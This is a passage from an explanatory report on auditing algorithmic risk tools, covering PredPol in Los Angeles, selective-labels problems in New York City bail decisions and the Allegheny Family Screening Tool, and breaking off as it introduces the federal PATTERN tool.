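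Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial gaps in arrests. In and around the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not. This conflicts with the reassuring result from Los Angeles, but the studies made different comparisons. Jabri compared boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes they were not told to patrol, whereas the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing the boxes. Her working paper had no data on where officers went, so it measures the effect of telling them to patrol.

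### What the audits changed

In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, asked its Office of the Inspector General to examine the department's data-driven programmes. The resulting *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) covered PredPol and Operation LASER, which targeted both places and individuals.

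Officers generally spent little time in the areas the programmes selected. Much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were out of service or only driving past, and automatic and manual records sometimes disagreed. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions about the effect on crime, which MuckRock reported in *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. If officers mostly ignored the areas PredPol selected, it could not have done much good or created much of a feedback loop.

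The clearest response came in April 2019, when the police chief, Michel Moore, planned to scrap the programme that listed people as likely to commit violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2019). PredPol, which focused on places, continued for another year. In October 2019 the commission's president asked the inspector general to keep checking whether PredPol affected some communities more than others (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

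The department stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Moore cited budget pressure from the pandemic and did not say that the software was biased, though the audit had already weakened the case for paying for it. Crime and policing both changed abruptly that spring, so comparing the months before and after could not show whether ending the programme helped.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and acquired some of its technology. Since February 2025, the EU has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

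Police still use such forecasts. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites the example of a knife-crime model deployed at West Midlands Police in England. One objection it lists is that a system can keep sending officers to the same places if its data include the crimes they discover there.

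## Bail in New York City: learning when some outcomes are never seen

Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether released defendants come back, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem that the lender had with the applicants it refused. Researchers have found a way to partly address it, because cases are assigned to judges largely by chance. The city also replaced its own risk tool in November 2019.

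### What the court record leaves out

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge notices things the score leaves out, such as whether relatives have come to court, and uses them well. She detains the 50 defendants who seem less reliable and releases the rest.

| Judge's decision | Defendants | Would miss court if released | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 50 | 5 (10%) | Yes |
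| Detain | 50 | 20 (40%) | No |
| Total | 100 | 25 (25%) | |

The record shows that 10% of defendants with this score miss court, but the true figure is 25%, and the gap would be wider if the judge were better at spotting risk. If the court's rule is to release anyone with a risk below 20%, a model trained on the record will recommend releasing all 100. The court will expect 10 of them to miss court, but 25 will.

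More cases of the same kind would not help. From the record alone, the true rate could be anything from 5%, if none of the detained defendants would miss court, to 55%, if all of them would. An auditor can narrow this range with an assumption, such as that detained defendants are between one and three times as risky as released ones. The range is then 10% to 20%, which excludes the true rate of 25%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods to calculate such ranges when judges act on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also offers only partial answers for that situation.

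There may be defendants whom no judge would release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the judges' agreement as evidence about these cases. If judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the model is trained as if such defendants would fail. But if the judges all make the same mistake, the model will learn it too.

The judge also doesn't fully control who goes free. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or doesn't. Two defendants with the same risk and bail can have different records in the data because one has more money.

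### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction to avoid guessing how detained defendants would have behaved. It starts with the most lenient judge, whose record has the fewest missing outcomes.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. An auditor ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's score and works out what would have happened if that judge had also jailed the 100 with the highest scores. If 40 of those 100 missed court, then 95 of the other 800 did, which is 17 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail. The auditor doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 900 of the ranked defendants.

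The comparison is fair only if cases reach the two judges almost at random, since otherwise the strict judge may have had riskier defendants. Some of the 17 could also be due to the lenient judge's skill in choosing the first 100 people to detain. The method can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants she detained would have done if released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and works out more formally what researchers can learn from differences between decision-makers.

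### What the comparison found in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from the current charge, criminal record and similar facts. They tested it on cases left out of the training data. Among cases from the same courthouse, day of the week and year, the defendants' recorded characteristics had no apparent relation to the judge's leniency. This supports the assumption that cases were assigned to judges at random, though it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

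Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk or been willing to accept it. To find out which, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency and examined which additional defendants the stricter judges jailed. The second most lenient group could have made all its extra detentions, compared with the most lenient group, from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group of defendants.

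The table compares the stricter judges with the most lenient group, then shows what they could have achieved by jailing the riskiest defendants first.

| | Increase in share jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Riskiest first, for the same fall | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Riskiest first, with the same jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

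The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the model made every decision. With the same number of people in jail, there would be 24.7% fewer missed court dates. With the same number of missed dates, the city could jail 41.8% fewer people. (The paper calls these reductions in "crime", but in the New York data it uses that word for failure to appear.)

These figures are less reliable than those in the table, because the simulation releases people whom judges had detained. The researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records, which would be badly wrong for the 100 defendants in the first example. They report qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges know, so some improvement was probably possible, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

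They also found reason to doubt that the judges' private information helped much. They trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This model did much better than the judges themselves. When a judge departed from what judges usually did with similar defendants, the departure more often reflected noise than useful private information.

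Judges might have had other aims, but the simulated policy also reduced violent crime and the proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) later re-examined how well the city's judges predict missed court dates. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The article also quotes the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who objects that when to jail someone is ultimately a philosophical and political question. Her objection applies to how many missed court dates a city should tolerate, but it has less force against the finding that judges could have achieved the same result with fewer people in jail.

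The same design can test for racial bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences between the city's judges to estimate the average risk of Black and white defendants, including those in jail. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained after they accounted for differences in risk.

### Judges who override a risk tool

A simulation in which a model makes every decision is weak evidence of what happens when judges see a score and can ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges received a recommendation and scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and of a new arrest. They detained 12% of the defendants the tool would have released, and released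 54% of those it would have detained.

Simply counting the overrides that turned out badly would be misleading. When a judge jails someone against the tool's advice, there is no outcome to count. A judge who releases more people will also tend to see more misconduct, even if she ranks defendants exactly as the tool does. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

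difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. The analysis compares a judge who releases 90% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 90% with the lowest scores. A positive difference in misconduct rates means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

The tool's misconduct rate is hard to know because judges detained some of the defendants it would have released. To estimate it, the researchers first took all the defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share that judge released. Suppose judges who released 80% of this group saw 10% misconduct, and those who released 90% saw 11%. A straight line through these points reaches 12% at full release, which is the estimate for the whole group. The researchers repeated this for other scores to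 get the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate. They then compared the judges with the tool and adjusted for chance variation in each judge's cases.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's would have been. They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this figure has a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 97%.

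The misconduct rate among the people released was 15.9%, while the estimate for all defendants, including those in jail, was 14.7%. If the estimate is right, the recorded rate was higher than the average risk, the reverse of what happened with the 100 defendants. The gap is only slightly larger than the estimate's standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so it could be due to chance.

The result depends heavily on the straight line. Without the comparison between judges, the detained defendants could all have been harmless or all have been dangerous, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious analysis extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst outcomes beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. In the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova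 and colleagues report the same 90% and 10%.

### What distinguished the better judges

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar criminal records and charges. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was among the better ones. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

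The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the tool ignored. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants also fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no significant reaction to such cases. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

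The better judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. A defendant who gets help with an addiction may be more likely to return to court, so some of the better judges may have reduced the risk without being any better at predicting it.

The method can estimate what share of judges did well, but most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to let only its better judges override the tool. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases did predict their performance in the second half, so the differences between them were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford when they set bail. A court could train some judges first and repeat the comparison to see whether the training helped.

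### Why fixed thresholds can lock in an error

The comparison between judges works only if they disagree. If every judge followed the same tool with the same threshold, there would be no lenient judge to learn from.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, analyse this problem with a formula for the value of a decision rule:

value = average of [chance of approval × (chance of success − *c*)].

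In lending, success means repayment, and *c* is the lowest chance of repayment at which a loan is worth making. If predictions are perfect and there are no fairness constraints, the best rule is to approve everyone whose chance of repayment is above *c* and reject everyone below it. But this kind of rule can perpetuate its own mistakes when predictions are imperfect. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if the first rule wrongly rejects a whole group, a new model can keep rejecting that group and still score as well as possible on the data collected under the first rule.

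Suppose a court releases anyone whose predicted risk of missing court is below 30%. The model gives a 40% risk to 200 defendants a year who live in another state, although their true risk is 15%. The court detains them all, so next year's data contain nobody from this group and cannot correct the error. This is a version of the hot stove effect, in which a bad experience leads to avoidance that prevents further learning, except that here the court avoids the group without having had a bad experience with it.

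Now suppose the court releases one in ten of these defendants at random. About 3 of the 20 people released will miss court. If their risk were 40%, the chance of 3 or fewer would be under 2%, so a single year would give strong evidence that the model is wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, which give every type of applicant or defendant some chance of approval. This is called exploration, because the organisation makes some decisions partly to learn from them. When the court retrains the model, it should count each of the 20 as ten people, the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects for police patrols.

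Their analysis assumes that nothing outside the record affects both the decision and the outcome, which is doubtful for ordinary bail decisions. The assumption is safer for defendants released by lottery, because no judge selected them.

### Randomising decisions about credit and liberty

A lender can calculate the cost of exploration. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,500, so a loan to someone with a 20% chance of default loses $500 on average. If the lender approves 100 such applicants at random to learn from the results, it should expect to lose $50,000. About 20 of the borrowers will default and end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

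A court can't put a comparable price on liberty, but the lottery would only need to release people. Jailing someone at random would teach the court nothing, because it already sees what happens when it releases similar people. So defendants in the lottery can only do better than under the existing rule. The risk falls on other people, especially if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A court could limit that risk by excluding anyone charged with violence, but it would then learn nothing about the cases where an error matters most.

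The harder objection is that two defendants with identical cases would be treated differently by chance. A judge should be able to give a reason for jailing someone other than the result of a random draw. In practice, though, chance already plays a large part. Law360's *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate* describes an analysis of more than 48,000 New York City cases, which found that defendants were substantially more likely to be detained if they came before one of fourteen judges. This doesn't justify deliberately randomizing decisions, but it is a good reason to learn as much as possible from the existing differences between judges before doing so.

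Changes in the law can also provide the missing outcomes. From 2020, New York judges could no longer set bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so some people whom judges might otherwise have jailed went free. According to Newsday, a state report on the first two years found no surge in missed court dates. The Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre at John Jay College, found no overall change in reoffending in cases where the law had removed judges' discretion. According to Davis Vanguard, it did find a nearly statistically significant increase among high-risk people who already had a pending case. A model trained only on people whom judges had chosen to release could easily have missed that difference.

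### New York's new release assessment

New York's judges have had a risk tool since 2003. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) interviews people after arrest and gives the court an assessment of how likely they are to return. The agency introduced a new version in November 2019, using more recent data to make its predictions more accurate (Fox and Peterson, 2020, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*). The revision took five years and cost $2.7 million, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* (New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice).

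The new tool is a points score. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment* says that the factors and formulas are public, and that people can inspect, challenge and correct the score in an individual case. This openness may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, replacing a similar points score with a machine-learning model would have lowered the misconduct rate by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

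The agency also expected the new version to recommend release for many more people. The tool has three recommendations: unconditional release, "consider all options", and no recommendation for unconditional release. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023 and reports that the tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of them. Better data can improve the estimate of how many of these people will miss court, but the city still has to decide how many missed dates it will accept to have fewer people in jail.

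Comparing court records from before and after the new tool's introduction cannot measure its effect, because the bail law changed about two months later and the pandemic then disrupted the courts and suspended use of the tool for six months. Introducing it in one borough at a time would have given a better comparison, at least until the pandemic.

In its validation plan, the New York City Criminal Justice Agency proposed checking how people used the tool as well as how well it predicted. Trained observers would go to court and record whether judges or lawyers mentioned the assessment or disputed its contents. Observers had already watched thousands of cases in 2018, which gave the agency a baseline. The agency also planned to break down results by race, sex and seriousness of the charge.

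The agency's validation of the new tool, *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025), was published five and a half years after the tool came into use. A validation can directly compare predictions with outcomes only for people who were released, so the uncertainty about all defendants shrinks as judges release more of them. If a court releases 90% of defendants and 15% of those released miss court, the true rate for all defendants must lie between 13.5% and 23.5%. For the judge who released half of her 100 defendants, the range was 5% to 55%.

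The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) has since examined how often judges follow the tool's recommendations. A judge who often disagrees with the tool could be one of the few who improve on it, so high agreement isn't evidence of good decisions. The city could find out which judges improve on the tool by comparing them with it at equal release rates, as Angelova and colleagues did elsewhere.

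It could also use the differences between judges to correct the tool itself. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) did this with New York City records, building experimental algorithms that allow for the unseen outcomes of people in jail. The corrected algorithms were more accurate and no longer treated people of different races differently when their underlying risk of misconduct was the same.

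## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County: changing how staff use a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Since August 2016, staff have used a risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which calls to investigate. The county has since changed what the model predicts, which records it uses, and what staff must do when a score is very high or very low. The tool is hard to audit because it predicts whether a judge will remove a child from home, which depends partly on what the county's own staff do. In bail cases, by contrast, the outcome is whether a released defendant comes to court.

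### How a call gets its score

State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, such as physical or sexual abuse, which make up about a fifth of calls. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) explains that staff have discretion over the rest, which include neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. Staff can investigate one of these calls ("screen in") or close it ("screen out").

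The call screener lists the people in the household and runs the tool, which looks them up in county records of earlier child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation and mental-health services. The model estimates each child's chance of removal from home within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of the children in the data used to build the model, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5% with the highest estimated risk.

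The screener sees one score for the whole call, the highest of any child in it, so larger families are more likely to get a high score. If each child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a call about three children would reach 18 about 39% of the time. Siblings share many records, so the real effect must be smaller. Still, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that 24% of calls fell under the county's rule for high scores, although scores of 18 to 20 cover only 15% of children.

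Screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate a call. If they do investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The county introduced the tool because screeners could not read all the available records for more than 80 decisions a day. Before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the calls that the model would have ranked lowest and closed a quarter of those it would have ranked highest.

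### What the county revised

| | Version 1 (August 2016) | Version 2 (December 2018) | Rules in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Removal from home, or another call | Removal from home | Removal from home |
| High scores | 18 or more for removal: a supervisor must approve closing the call | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger: investigation is the default, and a supervisor must justify an override in writing | 18 or more, with a child under 16: investigation is the default, and a supervisor can override it |
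| Low scores | No rule | 10 or less, all children 12 or older: closing the call is the default (added later) | 12 or less, all children 7 or older: closing the call is the default |

Version 1 combined two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted whether a child would be the subject of another call within two years after staff closed one. Screeners saw whichever score was higher.

Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the tool, give several reasons for dropping the second model. A high score from that model could reflect a custody dispute that led to repeated calls, and screeners often didn't think these cases needed an investigation. Black children were also more over-represented in calls than at any later stage, so a model that predicted calls tended to give them higher scores. Finally, a comparison with hospital records suggested that the second model added nothing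 useful to the first. Dropping it changed the tool's objective, as the new label did for the health risk score.

The inputs changed for more mundane reasons. The county stopped using welfare and food-benefit records because their new format no longer matched the data used to build the model. It dropped most of the mental-health fields because the definitions of diagnoses had changed. The developers' report doesn't give complaints about penalising poor or ill parents as a reason for these removals, though someone who saw only the new list of inputs might assume they were. The developers also added birth records and the nature of the allegation, which screeners had always relied on.

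The developers also corrected their accuracy figures. They had reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for version 1, but some children in the test data had siblings in the training data, which made the test too easy. For version 2 they put all the children on a call in either the training or the test data and found an AUC of 0.76, so the lower figure doesn't show that version 2 is less accurate. The AUC was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

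It is harder to say which audit prompted which change. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) credits an independent impact evaluation with helping to bring about version 2. The county published that evaluation four months after version 2 came into use, so the county presumably acted on earlier results. The specific reasons given in the developers' report come from their own hospital comparison, changes in the data and screeners' reactions.

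Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a review of how the county introduced the tool, recommended setting benchmarks and recording each change. The county documented version 2 in detail. For later changes to the rules, its 2024 paper mentions only leadership, staff suggestions and the county's own data analysis.

The county should audit the wider rule for low scores separately. Nobody visits a family after staff close a call, so a mistake may never be discovered. The county could check later calls and hospital visits for the families the wider rule added (those with a score of 11 or 12, or with a youngest child aged 7 to 11).

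### Removal measures risk and past practice

A model trained on removals reflects both the danger in children's homes and how caseworkers and judges responded to it. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 children under investigation, of whom 100 are in danger. The authorities remove 60 of those 100 in both neighbourhoods, but they also remove 45 of the 900 safe children in the first and 9 in the second. The removal rates are therefore 10.5% and 6.9%. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives children in the first neighbourhood higher scores for the same danger.

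The screening decision affects the label too, because a removal usually follows an investigation. If staff investigate one group of families more often, that group will have more removals even if its children are in no more danger, much as heavily patrolled areas have more recorded crime. The developers avoided this by training version 2 only on children whose calls staff had investigated, 45,801 of 82,211 records. But the selective labels problem arises again, because the model still has to score every new call, including the kinds that staff rarely investigated and for which it has the least training data.

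The developers acknowledge the concern that their model predicts the agency's response instead of the underlying danger. They tested this by linking the scores to visits at the children's hospital most families in the county use. The table gives odds ratios from their report. An odds ratio of 1.73 means the odds of a later visit were 73% higher for children with high-risk calls than for the others.

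| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Hospital injury records are useful evidence because child-protection staff don't decide which children go to hospital. Children with higher scores have more injuries, so the model has learned more than the agency's past decisions. The link is weaker for Black children. This could be because their past removals depended less on danger and more on agency practice, or because of differences in how families use the hospital.

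The developers included cancer as a check because abuse doesn't cause it. They found no strong correlation and concluded that the tool was "accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only". Their figures don't support the word "only". Among children who aren't Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the odds ratio for injuries from abuse. Part of the link with injuries in that group may therefore come from something other than abuse.

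The label also affects the main ethical argument for the tool. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an outside review found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time. The county cites a similar comparison from California, where 74.9% of the children a model ranked as riskiest later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked by a manual checklist. The model was also better at predicting further calls and confirmed allegations. But child-protection agencies help to produce or record all three outcomes, so a model's advantage in predicting them could be larger than any advantage in finding children in danger.

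### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, a fault in the county's database queries replaced some of the model's data about families with zeros, so screeners saw some incorrect scores, most only slightly off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared both sets with staff's decisions. The fault made possible a comparison that researchers could not ethically have set up by showing screeners false scores on purpose.

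The data covered 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, before and after the tool's launch. Staff clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all calls in both periods, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for calls whose correct score put them under the mandatory rule.

Staff also noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated, so staff had probably spotted real problems.

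Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, which can lead to investigations of families that have done nothing wrong. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that it marked by mistake. Some of the 57% would have led to an investigation anyway, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates below the very highest scores.

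De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the screeners did well partly because they could still open the original records, where the missing facts were correct. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and new staff may not do as well. The study counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the model should have produced, so it can't show whether staff notice when the model works as designed but overstates the danger, as in the neighbourhood with too many removals.

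Other research is less favourable about how staff and the tool work together. Kawakami and colleagues, whose interviews the county's 2024 paper summarises, found that screeners didn't know which facts the score used, and some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored scores in the middle of the range. They noticed very high and very low scores but rarely changed a decision because of them, often explaining that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. If Allegheny's screeners behave the same way, the default rules probably matter more than the scores. When the county introduced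 the defaults, 72% of calls fell under neither rule, so screeners saw only a score.

### Overrides and the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of Allegheny decisions with a simulation in which the score alone decided. In the simulation, the share of Black children whose calls led to an investigation was 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. When staff decided, the difference was 9 points. The staff's overrides at least narrowed a disparity, whereas judges' overrides of a bail tool mostly made decisions less accurate.

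The Associated Press reported the research in April 2022. County officials replied that the findings were hypothetical and that staff can always override the tool. Their objection is fair, because the county has never let the score decide alone, but the simulation shows what screeners would have to keep correcting if the county tightened its default rules.

The county's main evidence on race comes from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who studied how racial gaps changed after the county introduced the tool. They used calls the tool didn't affect as a comparison, to account for other changes over time. Among the highest-risk calls, the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. The county calls the study independent, although two of the three researchers helped build the tool.

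The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool against the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them against staff without it. If both studies are right, staff and the tool together produced a smaller gap than either would have alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked only at the first 17 months, found that the tool did not significantly change the gap.

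We can't tell from a smaller gap whether the decisions were correct. Equal rates would leave some Black children unprotected if those in these calls faced more danger on average, or lead to too many investigations if they faced less. Nobody can settle this with data on child removals, because past decisions about Black families contributed to those removals.

### Whether children are safer

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. Their second evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from the 17 months after October 2019. In the later period, staff investigated more high-risk calls and fewer low-risk ones, and the overall investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points. Removals within six months of an investigation fell significantly. They also fell for calls that the county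 must investigate by law, where the tool plays no part, but that fall was smaller and not significant.

The county suggests the tool may therefore have contributed to the fall in removals. The evidence is weak, because a significant fall in one group and an insignificant one in another don't show that the two falls differ. Other policies were also changing. The share of investigations that led the county to open a case dropped by 20% for discretionary calls and 18.4% for mandatory ones. The pandemic also covered most of the later period. Fewer removals could mean children were safer, or only that the county had become more reluctant to remove them.

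The evaluation also compares the later tool with no tool, so it can't show whether version 2 was better than version 1.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Grimon and Mills ran one in Larimer County, Colorado, giving call-screening staff a similar model for some calls but not others. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that access to the model cut the gap between Black and white children by 50% for investigations and by 56% for hospital stays due to injury. Both reductions were statistically significant. The hospital figure is especially valuable because the agency doesn't decide who is admitted to hospital. But a gap can shrink because fewer Black children are hurt or because more white children are, so a county considering such a tool should look at the injury rate in each group before relying on the 56%.

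Allegheny could run its own trial. Suppose 2% of children in discretionary calls go to hospital with an injury within a year, and the county wants to detect a fall to 1.5%. By the same statistical standards as the lender's audit, it would need about 10,800 children in each group. The second Stanford evaluation covered about 20,000 children from 17 months of these calls, so the county could enrol that many in roughly a year and a half. It might take somewhat longer because siblings tend to have similar outcomes, which increases the number of children needed. The county could use the same design to compare two versions of a default rule.

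### The dispute over disability

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published its own analysis in 2023. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, the analysis found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents.

The second finding is plausible given the inputs. Version 2's inputs still included whether, and how recently, each person in the household had used the county's mental-health services. Suppose two mothers have the same depression, and one sees a county therapist while the other pays for a private one. Only the first leaves a record the model can use. If such records raise the score, a parent who asks the county for help can look more dangerous than one who doesn't.

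The county's 2024 paper responds to criticism mainly by citing the studies of racial gaps. It also describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others were mostly negative about such tools, and says their concerns "did not appear justified". Neither of the county's summaries gives results for disabled parents, so the evidence on race leaves the complaint about them unanswered.

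*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter that campaigns against these tools, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026. It also reports that Oregon dropped its tool within weeks of an Associated Press investigation. In April 2026, Allegheny's website still described its tool as in use.

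In 2024 the county planned to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse. Nearly eight years after the tool's launch, it also listed evaluations of the tool's effect on child safety as future tasks. The feedback will be hard to get right because when a supervisor closes a high-scoring call and the child is not later removed from home, the child may have been safe or nobody may have checked.

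### The 2026 federal funding notice

The US Department of Health and Human Services is now funding more tools of this kind. *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), from its Administration for Children and Families (ACF), offers $6 million over three years to about ten state, territorial or tribal agencies, with projects due to start on 30 September 2026. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), an official said counties had tested promising uses and ACF wanted to support them at state level.

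The notice requires every applicant to explain how it will measure the project's outcomes and use the results to improve the work. Applicants must also say how they will monitor and recalibrate the model, review its thresholds and allow for overrides. Grant holders report on performance twice a year.

But the notice doesn't require a comparison group or an independent evaluator, and applicants propose their own outcomes. An agency could choose faster screening or fewer removals as its outcomes and never measure injuries. The evaluation plan is worth 10 of the 120 points, the same as the bonus for joining, or promising to join, a federal foster-care initiative. A state could win a grant with a before-and-after comparison that has the same weaknesses as Allegheny's.

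## PATTERN and other cycles required by law

The child-welfare grants let each agency choose how to judge its own tool, but the First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, is much more specific. It ordered the Justice Department to build a risk tool for federal prisoners, test it every year against what released prisoners went on to do, look for disparities between groups, and publish the results. The department has found and fixed errors this way. It has also reported the same racial disparities in one review after another, and no review published by August 2024 had tested the tool on people released since it came into use.

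### What the score decides

The tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for 15 facts about a prisoner, such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and courses completed. Men and women have separate scales for general reoffending and for violence. General reoffending means any new arrest (apart from minor traffic offences) or return to federal prison within three years of release. Each scale sorts people into minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the higher of the two results counts.

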